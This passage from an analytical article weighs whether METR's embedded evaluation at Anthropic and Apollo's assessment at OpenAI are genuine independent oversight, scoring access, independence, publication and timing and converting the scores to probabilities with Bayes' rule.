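| Timing | Unknown. The team can work during training, but it is unclear whether any decision has to wait for its findings | Unknown. The plan covers training and internal use, but the dispute leaves the schedule uncertain |
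| Independence | Unfavourable. METR lives on donations, but Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement | Unfavourable. OpenAI chose Apollo and decides how much it sees |
| Publication | Favourable. No veto, and METR can disclose redactions, though those in November were heavy | Favourable. Apollo writes its own conclusions and can explain its limits, but can't freely publish what staff tell it |
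| Traced effect | Unknown. Earlier METR work found new vulnerabilities, but the embedded team has had little time | Unknown. The assessment has barely begun |
| Promise against conduct | Favourable so far. One team got the promised kind of access about a month after the pledge | Unfavourable. The terms fall short of employee-like access |

Some of these marks are debatable. Someone who thinks payment matters more than the choice of evaluator would mark METR's independence as favourable. Apollo's publication terms pass because OpenAI can't hide that it refused, but only narrowly, since the attestation rule could remove some of Apollo's most important findings.

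Neither programme gets credit for effects that came before it. METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to revise a section of its February risk report as METR's updated review anticipated. That was a change of wording, which ranks near the bottom of the scale of effects, and METR achieved it without anyone embedded at the company.

### One update in odds

Bayes' rule can turn these marks into a rough probability that each partnership is genuine. The likelihood ratios below are assumptions, with a low set for a sceptical reader and a high set for a generous one. Both sets start from even odds. A row marked unknown gets a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged.

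| Row | METR, low | METR, high | Apollo, low | Apollo, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Timing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Publication | 1.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Traced effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise against conduct | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All rows multiplied | 1.11 | 6.75 | 0.18 | 1.31 |
| Probability that the partnership is genuine | 53% | 87% | 16% | 57% |

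The high ratio for METR's access is based on the assumption that a company seeking cover would seldom let outsiders use nearly the same tools as its own risk team. The low ratio is based on the assumption that six guests are a small burden for a rich company, and that Anthropic may have described their access generously. For Apollo, the high ratio of 0.9 applies if the narrow start is mostly a practical matter, and the low ratio of 0.4 applies if it is a sign that OpenAI doesn't want answers to the four questions. The independence ratios are the same for both and fairly close to 1, because nearly every AI company chooses its own evaluators. The ratios for promises are modest because that row overlaps with access, and counting the same fact twice would exaggerate the result.

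Anthropic's programme does better under either set of assumptions, but the ranges overlap. A reader who is sceptical about Anthropic and generous to OpenAI would give the two almost the same probability. If that reader also gave no weight to Anthropic's account of METR's access, Anthropic's probability would drop from 53% to 48%.

Changing only the access ratio from low to high raises METR from 53% to 70% and Apollo from 16% to 29%, more than the same change to any other row that already has evidence.

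The traced effect could matter much more once an evaluator has reported a problem. Suppose each evaluator reports a serious fault, and a visible response is four times as likely from a genuine partnership as from one that is cover. The absence of a visible response then has a ratio of 0.25, as in the earlier example of a known serious fault.

| What happens after a serious finding | METR, low | METR, high | Apollo, low | Apollo, high |
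|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company visibly responds | 82% | 96% | 43% | 84% |
| The company does not visibly respond | 22% | 63% | 4% | 25% |

Even a generous reader would be less confident in METR's programme than before if a single finding were ignored. One good response would raise a sceptic's confidence in Apollo's programme from 16% to 43%, despite everything that went wrong in its first three weeks.

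### What would change the verdicts

A broader scope would improve OpenAI's mark for access if Apollo confirms that it can now assess all four claims. Removing the list of approved employees would also help. For Anthropic, the most useful document would be METR's own account of what it requested and what it was refused. If that account showed that some systems were entirely off limits, Anthropic would lose its favourable mark.

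Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model until at least January, so METR could report a concern before the company commits most of the computing power. At OpenAI, four months from the announcement would be mid-March. A dated finding would count in the programme's favour on timing if it arrived before OpenAI allowed internal use of a new model, but a report on a model already in wide use would not.

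OpenAI's next decision about Apollo will be good evidence on independence. Apollo has publicly embarrassed the company, so a renewal on equal or better terms would suggest that OpenAI tolerates criticism. A quiet ending in March would suggest that it doesn't, though Apollo might also leave by choice. Anthropic will face the same test after METR's next harsh report. Anthropic could improve its mark sooner by agreeing to a fixed term with limited grounds for ending it.

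The first report from METR's embedded team will show whether narrow redactions leave readers more evidence than they got in November. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, "no veto" will mean much less than it seemed to in October. Readers can check Apollo's reports for how often OpenAI declined to attest to something and whether those refusals mostly concern one subject.

Anthropic's next risk report is the best place to look for an effect of METR's work, because METR has already explained which evidence about safeguards was inadequate. A similar check will be possible at OpenAI once Apollo reports a fault.

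OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise, since he doesn't seem to have set a deadline, and Anthropic could still break Amodei's, which was for "ongoing" access. If METR's team has left by next summer without a good explanation, the early start will be weak evidence of a genuine partnership.

### Common errors

OpenAI named four partners in one day and Anthropic has named three, with more in discussion, but these numbers don't show what any partner is allowed to examine. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't the independent check that the word "assessor" suggests.

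Apollo complained publicly within three weeks, while METR has made no comparable public complaint about its access at Anthropic. METR's silence is some evidence that it is satisfied, but it may also be negotiating privately or saving its criticisms for a report. Companies with no embedded evaluators have no such disputes, but that is not a reason to rate them above OpenAI.

A partner's methods and contract deserve as much attention as its reputation. METR's reputation was the same in June, when OpenAI had to approve its post, as in October, when Anthropic gave up its veto, but the terms changed how much METR could tell the public. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Even a very good team inside a company may produce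 findings that nobody else can repeat.
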